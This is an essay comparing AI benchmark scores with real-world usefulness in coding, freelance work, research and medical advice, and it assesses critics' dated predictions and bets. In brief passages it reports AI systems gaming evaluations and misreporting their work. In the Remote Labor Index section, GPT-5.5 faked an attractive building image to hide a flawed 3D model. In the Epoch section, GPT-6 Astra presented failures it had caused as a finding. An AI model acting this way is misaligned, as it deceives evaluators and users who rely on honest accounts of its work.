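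If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task would score 70%, so a model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones too. By the engineers' count, the top model must have gained at least 14 points from broken tasks. Lenient tests explain part of this, but the engineers considered them the main fault in only 9.4% of the benchmark. The model may also have guessed unstated requirements, its training data may have included the solutions, or the engineers may have been too quick to call a task broken. In any of these cases, 80.3% is a poor estimate of the share of such coding tasks a model can do.

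### What maintainers would accept

In March 2026, METR (2026) published a study of AI-written patches that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5 from September 2025, and decided whether they would merge each one into the project. They also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, and METR didn't tell them who had written each patch.

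The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes, although the projects had merged all of them. METR adjusts for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% would count as 50%. After that adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were still an average of 24 percentage points below their test scores.

Without the adjustment, METR's averages imply that maintainers rejected a little over 60% of the AI patches that had passed the tests, compared with 32% of human fixes. Strict or inconsistent reviewing could therefore account for about half of the AI rejections, and worse patches for the rest. Some patches didn't fix the bug or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written, and code quality was the main thing that improved between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

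The comparison put the models at a disadvantage because each had a single attempt, while human developers usually revise their work after review. METR thinks that better instructions could fix many of the problems and doesn't claim to have found a limit on what models can do. But its result does confirm that a model scoring 60% on SWE-bench Verified could not have handled 60% of such issues to the maintainers' satisfaction.

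METR also had maintainers look at failed patches for 27 issues, and they found a wrongly rejected patch for only one. This is compatible with OpenAI's audit, because faulty tests can be common among the hardest problems even if most patches that fail are wrong.

### A randomized trial with experienced developers

Most programmers use AI as an assistant, so a model's solo work may be a poor guide to how much it helps them. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, measured the help directly in a trial for METR. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks from projects that they had worked on for five years on average. For each task, the equivalent of a coin flip determined whether they could use AI. Because they had defined the tasks beforehand, they couldn't make AI look better by splitting the work into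 smaller pieces. The researchers then calculated

(average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1.

The developers took 19% longer with AI. Beforehand, they expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

Leading models could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified at the time, which gave no reason to expect a slowdown. The trial is therefore good evidence that test scores were a poor guide to usefulness in this setting, though the setting was a difficult one for AI. The developers knew their code extremely well, the projects averaged 1.1 million lines and had high standards, and only 44% of the developers had used the main AI tool before. Becker and colleagues warned against concluding that AI was useless elsewhere or that later models wouldn't help in the same setting.

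The choice of tasks may also have counted against AI. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant reports holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk having to do without it. This became a serious problem in the follow-up, which began in August 2025 and covered more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) gives these estimates:

| | Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
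|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR considers the follow-up unreliable. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had left out some tasks for the same reason.

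Suppose, for example, that a developer's tasks all normally take equally long, and that AI halves the time for 30% of them and makes no difference to the others. AI then saves 15% of the developer's total time, but if developers withhold exactly the tasks that AI speeds up from the trial, it will find no effect.

METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger than its estimates, and METR (2026) wrote in a progress report that the new data suggest "material acceleration". A speedup is plausible, but both intervals include zero, so the trial alone doesn't establish one.

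### Half the time or four times in five

METR's time horizons measure progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete. The writer Philipp Dubach reports that the horizon at a 50% success rate was 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the main models in the 2025 trial, and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, released a year later.

Few people would give a job to an assistant who fails half the time, so METR also calculates horizons for 80% success. These are much shorter. Suppose, for illustration, that halving the length of a task doubles a model's odds of success. If its 50% horizon is *h*, its chance of completing a task of length *t* is

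*h* / (*h* + *t*).

With a 50% horizon of 12 hours, the model would complete 80% of tasks that take a person 3 hours, and 98% of those that take about 15 minutes. Real success rates may fall faster or more slowly as tasks get longer. METR's tasks are also tidier than most company work, as Dubach notes, and progress on messier work may be slower.

### Twice as many pull requests

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests (proposed sets of code changes) they merged each month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average number of pull requests per active developer slightly more than doubled, from 21.2 a month to 44.3.

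AI probably didn't cause all of that increase. When He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, and allowed for changes that affected everyone in the same month, they estimated a gain of about 1.5 times. Two other methods put the average gain at 14% to 18%, although He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use. Output rose by 12% when a developer started using AI and kept growing for months, so short experiments may miss most of the benefit.

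The developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting up their work, since the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. But the gain was 44% in projects created since 2022 and only 12% in older ones, where it could have been due to chance. The smaller gain in older projects fits the result of METR's 2025 trial, which used large, mature projects.

Much of the burden fell on code reviewers. The number of pull requests roughly tripled, while the number of reviewers grew by half. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. AI tools took over much of the reviewing. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes didn't rise, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but this measure wouldn't reveal slower damage, such as code that becomes harder to change each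 year. The company had no limits on spending for AI tools and was keen to use them, so He and colleagues regard their estimates as an upper bound for the industry.

### From lines of code to releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied over 100,000 developers on GitHub. They compared each one who adopted AI with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. For developers who had adopted all three generations of tools (autocomplete, agents that work alongside a person, and agents that work alone), they estimated these increases:

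| Measure | Multiple of previous level |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions published for users) | 1.3 |

The 180% rise in commits therefore came with only 30% more releases. Demirer and colleagues explain this by bottlenecks, since people still have to review the code and decide what to publish. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In a simple version with one stage and equal weights, where *A* is AI's output and *H* is human effort, this gives

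total output = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3).

If *A* and *H* both start at 1, doubling *A* raises total output by 21%. Even unlimited AI output would raise the total by only 26%, unless people also did more or AI took over some of their work.

The number of releases is an imperfect measure because each release may now contain more improvements than before. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces. The number of new apps rose overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four. The new apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them. The data also leave out software that companies write for their own use.

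Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard found a similar result with a smaller gain in code. AI raised the amount of code by 30% but had no statistically significant effect on the amount of completed software, according to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*. The average review lengthened from 7.03 days to 10.48.

### Bun and the laboratories' own figures

The AI-assisted port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, to the programming language Rust is an impressive example on the other side. It covered 535,496 lines in 11 days, or nearly 49,000 lines a day. Nobody would have expected that from studies of average developers. But a port avoids some of the usual bottlenecks, because the old program already defines what the new one should do and developers can compare the two automatically. The speed also doesn't show how reliable or maintainable the new code is.

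AI companies say that AI writes most of their code. Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. This self-reported figure doesn't show how much output grew. Output would be five times as high only if people still wrote as much code as before. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI was responsible for about 90% of pull requests by the end of the study, but output had only doubled. AI had mostly replaced typing that people would otherwise have done.

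Anthropic's staff made a bolder claim in informal polls. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of its best internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR, which spent 11 weeks examining the company's data, estimated that its models' benchmark scores were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR called the polls very weak evidence and warned that its own estimate relied on tasks that are easy to check. Outsiders can't verify much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic removed it.

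### How much of the gap has closed

Experienced developers have probably gone from losing time with AI in early 2025 to saving time with it, though nobody has a reliable figure for how much. In a survey by METR (2026), people estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable a year later. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates, perhaps because they knew that developers in the 2025 trial had thought AI sped them up when it slowed them down.

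Newer models continue to make a practical difference. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study from November, participants spent eight hours speeding up a program that trains a model. METR randomly assigned them to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. The study had no group working without AI, and the task's goal was easy to measure.

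Faulty tests account for only part of the gap between scores and usable software. They distorted scores in both directions, but better tests of the same kind wouldn't measure whether a patch is readable or whether anyone needs it. The models' shortcomings were a large part of the gap in 2025, when maintainers rejected working patches for poor quality. METR's review only covers models up to September 2025, so it can't show how much patch quality has improved since.

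The work around the code now looks like the largest part of producing usable software, at least for publicly released software. Developers who use every generation of AI tools make 2.8 times as many commits but only 1.3 times as many releases, a difference that coding tests don't measure. It could shrink if AI reviewed code well enough for people to trust it. The company in He and colleagues' study has already moved in that direction, but so far the main evidence that this is safe is that the rate at which changes are undone has stayed stable.

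## From test scores to other kinds of work

Programming is easier to test than most work because a computer can run the result. Researchers can't test a legal memo or a kitchen design that way, so they have to pay professionals to judge the AI's work, or watch what happens when people use it.

They are asking about external validity, which is whether a test result holds outside the test. A test can lack it and still have construct validity. For example, a medical licensing exam may measure medical knowledge well but poorly predict whether patients who consult a model will go to hospital in time, which also depends on what they tell it. Conversely, a spam filter that only recognises one web address has no general ability to detect fraud, but its test score will hold up in use for as long as the fraudsters keep that address.

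Narayanan, who had doubted that bar exam scores carry over to legal work, has since worked with Sayash Kapoor on two of the studies described below, one on research agents and one on reliability.

### Work samples and freelance projects

OpenAI tried to measure performance on paid work more directly by testing models on samples of that work instead of exam questions. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,320 tasks collected from professionals in 44 occupations, who had an average of 14 years' experience. For 220 of these tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared a professional's finished work with a model's. They weren't told which was which, though they could sometimes guess, since Grok's responses occasionally included its name. Claude Opus 4.1, the best of seven models, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons.

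In the same month, *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reported a far lower score for whole freelance projects. The researchers bought most of the 240 projects from freelancers on Upwork, a site where clients hire people for online work. AI agents, which can use software tools over many steps, received each project's brief and files. The best agent produced acceptable work for 2.5% of the projects.

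| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Documents, spreadsheets and slides, with some media files | 3D models, architecture, video, audio, data analysis |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 28.9 hours (median 11.5) |
| Success | Experts think the work at least as good as the professional's | The same, and a reasonable client would accept it |
| Best score, October 2025 | 47.6% | 2.5% |

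The two tests have similar standards of success and both used models from 2025, so neither the standards nor the models explain much of the difference. Tasks that take people longer are usually harder for AI, but the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) reports that this rule does not hold for the freelance projects. The kind of work therefore explains the difference better than task length does. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval's tasks as ones that many professions share, such as writing and web search, at which models were already fairly good. Many freelance projects instead require specialised design software.

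Both tests also leave out parts of real jobs. Patwardhan and colleagues put all the necessary context into the request and found that models did worse when given less. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that required talking to the client.

A model can save time even if most of its work is unusable. Suppose that checking its work takes *r* hours, doing the job yourself takes *H* hours, and the model's work is usable with probability *p*. If you try the model first and do the job yourself when it fails, the expected time is

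*r* + (1 − *p*)*H*,

which is less than *H* only if *p* is greater than *r*/*H*. For a 7-hour task with an hour of checking, the model has to succeed more than 14% of the time. At 47.6%, you would need about 4.7 hours on average instead of 7. For a 28.9-hour project the threshold is about 3.5%, so at 2.5% the attempt would waste time. (This ignores the model's price and any use you could make of a flawed draft.)

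By July 2026 the best agent was well past that threshold. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported results for three newer models. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 16.1% of projects, Claude Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%. The evaluators had finished only 218 of Fable 5's projects when the US government restricted access to the model, but even if it had failed all the others, its score would have been 14.6%.

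Some of the improvement may come from the software around the models. 新智元 explains that a second agent now played a demanding client and sent flawed work back for correction. Fable 5 could also spend up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models. Clients could use the same setup, so the gain in what AI can do is real, but the scores don't compare the models on equal terms.

People still have to do the grading. AI judges tried by the Center for AI Safety gave GPT-5.5 a score almost three times too high. On one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a building while its actual 3D model was flawed, and a judge would have had to open the model to notice. Human evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, according to Scale Labs, which helped develop the index, but agreement that high is easy to reach when nearly all the work fails.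 Two evaluators who each accepted a random 3% of projects would agree about 94% of the time.

### Research tasks

Epoch AI tested whether models could do its own employees' work, including graphic design and planning research. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee. But Epoch would have rejected or revised every output. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing such short outputs that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models.

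Epoch had dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing tasks once a model can do them keeps the test useful, but the remaining score then understates how much of Epoch's work AI can do. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including the two in the title, met Epoch's standard for employees.

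A harder test used research questions whose answers weren't public. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) took two questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to write its own paper on each, with $3,000 for its own use and additional money for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed Claude's papers and gave them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

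The agents did all the engineering, including repairing faulty computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. Before the test, nine of 11 expert collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix, which proved too pessimistic.

The agents' judgment was much worse. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both gave up their most ambitious ideas after small, inconclusive tests. An AI reviewer repeatedly told them their drafts weren't good enough, but they added caveats instead of rethinking the research. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues tried one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, it failed in much the same ways.

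Two questions are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. No person attempted the questions in six days, and the original authors had spent months on them. The result shows that the agents fell well short of publishable research, but not how a researcher would have done in the same time.

AI-written papers had passed peer review before, one for a workshop and another for a main conference. Kirgis and colleagues consider this weak evidence, because a developer can submit many papers and report only the acceptances. Humans had also given some help with the conference paper's manuscript.

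### Medical advice

Medicine offers a more direct test of whether exam scores carry over to practice. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they normally would at home.

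| | Named at least one relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% |
| Model, at some point in a conversation with a participant | 66% to 73% |
| Participant's final answer after using a model | under 34.5% |

The control group did significantly better than the people with models at naming a relevant condition, and about equally well at choosing what to do.

The table shows two separate losses, the first of which happened in the conversation. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, and in 16 of them the participant's first message left out necessary information. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

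The second loss came when participants chose which suggestions to believe. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were right. Of the conditions participants listed, 38.7% were right, so they picked out the correct suggestions barely better than chance. In the table, a model gets full credit for one relevant condition even if it also lists several wrong ones, so the 94.9% figure overstates how much its answers would help a patient.

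Scores on exam questions did not predict these results. The researchers took 236 questions on the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark made from licensing exams. In several cases a model scored over 80% on the questions for a scenario while under 20% of the participants using it got the scenario right. Replacing the participants with language models that played patients didn't predict the results well either. The simulated patients did better than the real people, and the two groups' results were only weakly related.

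The critics were therefore right that these models' exam scores overstated their usefulness to the public. The finding may not apply to newer models, which could be better at asking for missing details, and it doesn't apply to all users. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* describes a randomized trial with 68 students. Those with a language model chose the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the others. Medical training may have helped the students judge the model's suggestions, although the two studies also used different cases.

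### Average success and reliability

An average success rate of 70% can describe two very different agents. One solves the same 70% of tasks every time and always fails on the rest. The other has a 70% chance of success on every task. If you choose a task at random and run it five times, the first agent will succeed all five times with a probability of 70%. For the second, the probability is

0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17, or 17%.

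A company could give the first agent the tasks it can do and leave the rest to people, but it would have to check everything the second agent did. Ordinary benchmark scores don't distinguish between the two agents, because evaluators usually run each task only once.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure the difference by running each task five times. If *p* is the share of runs that succeed on a task, the agent's consistency is the average over all tasks of

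(2*p* − 1)².

With many runs, the first agent would score 1 and the second 0.16. Rabanser and colleagues average this score with other measures of consistency, such as whether the agent takes similar steps each time. Their overall reliability score combines consistency with robustness (whether the agent copes with reworded instructions or faulty tools) and predictability (whether its stated confidence matches its results).

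One study tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks, one of general assistant tasks and one of customer service. Accuracy rose substantially, but reliability rose only moderately in customer service and barely at all on the assistant tasks. The newer models were better at estimating their chances of success and broke fewer rules, but they still often failed tasks they had solved in another run.

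By this measure, reliability has clearly risen more slowly than accuracy. But the measure counts consistent failure as reliability. An agent whose success rate on every task rises from 10% to 90% has a consistency score of 0.64 both before and after, even though its chance of five successes in a row rises from 1 in 100,000 to 59%. The reliability score can therefore rise slowly while the agent quickly becomes more dependable for users.

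How much reliability a user needs depends on whether anyone checks the work. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent with a 90% success rate and unpredictable failures may be a useful assistant but unacceptable where nobody reviews its work.

### Why scores and practical results differ

The gap has three plausible explanations: models may lack an ability the work requires, tests may leave out part of the job, or people and companies may be slow to adapt.

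Slow adaptation can't explain the results on freelance projects or at Epoch, because no company had to reorganise anything. The agents had the files and tools, but people who knew the work still rejected most of what the agents produced, so those systems lacked something the work required. The rise from 2.5% to 16.1% is evidence that this limit isn't fixed.

The first two explanations overlap, since tests often leave out the parts of a job that models are weak at. Exams don't require a model to notice a flaw in its own experiment or to draw out a symptom that a patient hasn't mentioned. The medical study also supports the third explanation, because participants often ignored correct suggestions. But better instructions for users would solve only part of the problem, because two-thirds of the models' suggestions were wrong.

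Effects on the wider economy are harder to interpret. Hong and colleagues observe that AI's economic impact seems to be growing more slowly than the number of benchmarks on which it has surpassed people. Any of the three explanations could produce this pattern, so it gives critics only weak support. Patwardhan and colleagues note that electricity and computers often took years or decades to spread through the economy.

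Clients seem to be adapting. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that demand for freelance work was shifting and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and more hours. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this finding, and larger budgets don't show that the work is more productive. But if clients are reorganising projects around AI, a test that uses a fixed set of older projects will miss some of AI's value, because it only measures how well AI does the work clients used to order.

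## Critics' dated predictions and bets

Few critics put dates on their predictions. Gary Marcus did so several times, and other people bet money on what AI would or wouldn't be able to do by a given date. Forecasters also competed to predict benchmark scores. The forecasters' results help in judging the critics, because a critic who underestimated progress may only have made the same mistake as nearly everyone else.

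### Marcus's tasks for 2027 and 2029

In 2022 Elon Musk said he expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2029. Marcus offered him a $100,000 bet against it in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, which lists five things Marcus predicted AI would not be able to do in 2029. Musk would win if AI could do at least three of them. Others matched the offer, raising the stake to $500,000, as Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) announced in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*. A week after Marcus's original offer, Musk had not replied.

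In December 2024, Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, accepted a similar bet from Marcus, wagering that AI would be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. According to Marcus and Brundage's *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, a panel of judges will decide the outcome. Developers may adapt a system to each task at modest cost, for instance $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, but ten completely separate systems wouldn't count.

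Nobody has ruled on either list yet. In *2025 in AI predictions*, part of a yearly review, Jessica Taylor judged that AI could perhaps do the reading task by the end of 2025, but could not do any four of the ten tasks. The table shortens the wording of the tasks and adds later evidence.

| AI will be able to… | Deadline | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and explain the plot and the characters' motives | 2027 and 2029 | Open. Models get about half the answers on some video tests without the video, so high scores there prove little. |
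| Do the same for a new novel, going beyond the literal text | 2027 and 2029 | Perhaps met |
| Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without obvious inventions | 2027 | Open |
| Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it | 2027 | Partly met. GPT-6 Astra mastered the small games in ARC-AGI-3, but most video games are more complex. |
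| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing any cases | 2027 | Open |
| Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language | 2027 and 2029 | Open. The port of Bun was far longer, but it had an existing program to copy. |
| Write Pulitzer-caliber books with little or no human help | 2027 | Probably not met |
| Write Oscar-caliber screenplays in the same way | 2027 | Probably not met |
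| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber discoveries in the same way | 2027 | Probably not met, though models have solved open problems in mathematics |
| Turn published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check | 2027 and 2029 | Open |
| Work as a competent cook in any kitchen | 2029 | Open. The 2027 bet leaves out physical tasks. |

There is little direct evidence on the creative tasks. *Hurtling through 2026*, a mid-2026 check of one person's forecasts, covers a somewhat easier goal, which was for AI to turn a one-paragraph request into an original ten-hour text adventure as good as an admired existing game. The forecaster consulted two leading models, which agreed that AI clearly couldn't do this yet.

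The three tasks that call for prize-winning work will probably decide the 2027 bet, because Brundage loses if AI can do the other seven but none of these. The 2022 list has no such tasks and requires AI to do only three of five. Forecasts on the site Metaculus reflect this difference. In a January 2025 copy of its page *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, forecasters gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning the 2027 bet. But on a related question, they gave a 96% chance that AI would do more than two of his five 2022 tasks before 2030, in which case he would have lost to Musk.

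Some tasks also require more reliability than they seem to. After a mathematician objected to the proof task, Marcus and Brundage limited it to papers that build on results already available in computer-checkable form, but AI must succeed on all 20 papers. A program that could handle 95% of such papers would pass only about a third of the time.

The stakes are $20,000 from Brundage against $2,000 from Marcus. Brundage breaks even if his chance of winning, *p*, satisfies

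*p* × 2,000 = (1 − *p*) × 20,000, or *p* ≈ 91%.

Anyone who thought AI had less than a 91% chance of success should have preferred Marcus's side, even if they expected it to succeed. If the ten tasks were equally likely and independent, a 91% chance would require a probability of about 89% for each. A win for Marcus would therefore be good evidence that Brundage was overconfident, but not that Marcus was right about the limits of AI. Both men warn readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds.

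In September 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said AGI had arrived, and Marcus responded by pointing to the ten tasks. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accused Marcus of moving the goalposts, since several of the tasks look more like tests of superintelligence. He had published the tasks 20 months before Astra came out, so he didn't invent them to deny that it was AGI. But in 2022 he had been willing to concede AGI if a system completed three much easier tasks. The terms of the 2024 bet also describe success on eight tasks as strong evidence of generality, but not as a requirement for it.

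### A bet on five pictures

In June 2022, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 could draw a fox, an astronaut and lipstick, but when asked to put the lipstick on the fox, it tended to put it on the astronaut. Scott Alexander expected a few months of research to fix such mistakes. A reader called Vitor replied that really solving the problem seemed "AI-complete", meaning as hard as building a generally intelligent machine. They bet $100 on whether, by June 2025, an image model could produce a correct image for three of five prompts, with ten tries at each. One prompt asked for a stained-glass library scene in which a raven sits on a woman's shoulder and holds a key.

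Alexander declared victory after three months, in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. Readers objected, and a professional data-labelling team rejected his claim. Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the later history:

| Date | Model | Prompts right |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 |
| September 2022 | Google's Imagen | 3 according to Alexander, 1 according to the labelling team |
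| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2, according to the labelling team |
| December 2024 | Google's Imagen 3 | 3, according to Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 |

(*Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* gave that model 4.)

The bet's official judge agreed in 2025 that Alexander had won. Vitor was wrong, unless GPT-4o already counts as a general intelligence. Other people, however, had expected success too soon. On Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022), forecasters gave a 90% chance that a model would satisfy the labelling team in 2023, but none did.

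In *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted the result but not Alexander's description of it as mastery of "compositionality", the ability to combine parts correctly. The terms of the bet support him. If a model gets one image in ten right, its chance of at least one success in ten tries is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65,

and its chance of succeeding on three or more of the five prompts is about 77%. A model that fails nine times out of ten would probably have won the bet. GPT-4o did much better than that, since it got all five right on the first try.

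Marcus also suspected that companies had trained on the published prompts. He asked GPT-4o to draw a new scene with a one-armed person, a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear and other figures, and it failed four times in a row. But it correctly drew another new scene, a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top, so memorisation is unlikely to explain all its success. Alexander had also found a failure, using a prompt that combined most of the old ones.

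Marcus then predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027, because of limitations inherent in language models. He had found half a dozen in less than an hour. "Easy to find" alone leaves plenty of room for argument, but the prediction would be easy to check if he and Alexander agreed to use that rate as the standard.

### Chollet on language models and AGI

In 2024 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked François Chollet why the best language model shouldn't be able to saturate ARC within a year. *On the Dwarkesh Chollet podcast and the cruxes of scaling* reports that Chollet called it an empirical question, but doubted that larger language models alone would solve the test and thought existing methods had reached a plateau. His colleague Mike Knoop added that the longer ARC went unsolved, the more plausible a plateau would look. By that reasoning, a plateau became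 less plausible in December, when o3 scored 75.7%.

Chollet has a reasonable answer. In 2025, The Decoder reported, he argued that making models bigger no longer advanced real intelligence. He pointed to GPT-4.5, a very large model that did badly on ARC, and credited recent progress to methods that let a system adapt during the test. The summary of his conference talk that year, *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, again says that large-scale pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to predict text, has reached a plateau "on true generalization".

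His narrow claim about pretraining may be right, but it is hard to test on leading models because they all get a lot of further training. Many people drew a broader forecast from it, that products built on language models would soon stop improving at unfamiliar problems, and that forecast was badly wrong.

Chollet also said in 2024 that OpenAI had "basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years" by drawing the industry into language models. *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) repeated the remark a month after Astra's release. Nobody can test the claim, because nobody knows how AI would have developed otherwise. But it becomes less plausible the faster language models improve at the tests Chollet designed.

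By 2026 his forecasts were quite different. Users in a Hacker News discussion quoted his comments on ARC-AGI-3. In February, before the benchmark's release, he expected systems to saturate it in "about one year" and said scores would rise fast if the big laboratories targeted it. After Astra's result in September, he said progress had "happened about 2x faster than I anticipated". He thought the pace would surprise many people and the new models would challenge views they had formed from earlier ones. He didn't give a new date for AGI.

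His account is fair, except that Astra needed the setup that preserved its memory to come near 100%. Extending the trend would have worked about as well as his expertise. In July, when the best score was 7.8%, Alberto observed in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that a line through the scores would reach the top by the end of the year, which also turned out to be too late.

Chollet had been too cautious about his own test, but he wasn't pessimistic about computing in general. In 2021 he predicted that most sciences would become branches of computer science within 10 to 20 years. According to Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028*, he now thinks this is "looking obvious by the day".

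### Forecasts of MATH and MMLU scores

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues created MMLU and MATH, a set of difficult problems from high-school mathematics contests. When they published MATH in 2021, the best model solved about 7% of it, and larger models did only slightly better than smaller ones. If that trend continued, they wrote, substantial progress would take "algorithmic improvements, rather than just scale".

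That year the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt paid for a forecasting contest on both tests. The entrants included superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events. The newsletter Planned Obsolescence compares their forecasts with what happened:

| | Earlier best score | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 44% | 57% | 68% |
| MATH | 7% | 13% | 50% |

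The gain on MMLU was nearly twice what the forecasters had expected, and the gain on MATH was about seven times what they had expected. They had thought even a score of 20% on MATH extremely unlikely. Steinhardt himself had expected even lower scores on MATH, although he believed he expected faster progress than most of his colleagues did.

Hendrycks and colleagues' claim held up better than the forecasters' predictions because they had stated a condition instead of a date. Google's model that reached 50% was larger than earlier ones, but it also had extra training on mathematical text, wrote out its steps and took a majority vote among many attempts, so scale alone did not produce the result. Anyone who concluded from the Hendrycks paper that progress would be slow was still wrong, because the other improvements arrived within 18 months.

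Some forecasters learned from the experience. In mid-2022 Steinhardt predicted the next year's MATH and MMLU scores, and both results fell near the middle of his range. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament later that year, superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts and tried to persuade each other. Steinhardt thought the AI researchers did reasonably well on both benchmarks, while the superforecasters' predictions were again too low.

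Both groups also expected the most expensive training run in 2030 to cost only $100 million to $180 million. A Planned Obsolescence post predicted that one would cost more than $1 billion by 2025. A reader of the post noticed that the experts had started with much higher figures and lowered them after talking to the superforecasters. Someone who understands a test's weaknesses can still misjudge how fast scores will rise, because that depends partly on how much companies spend.

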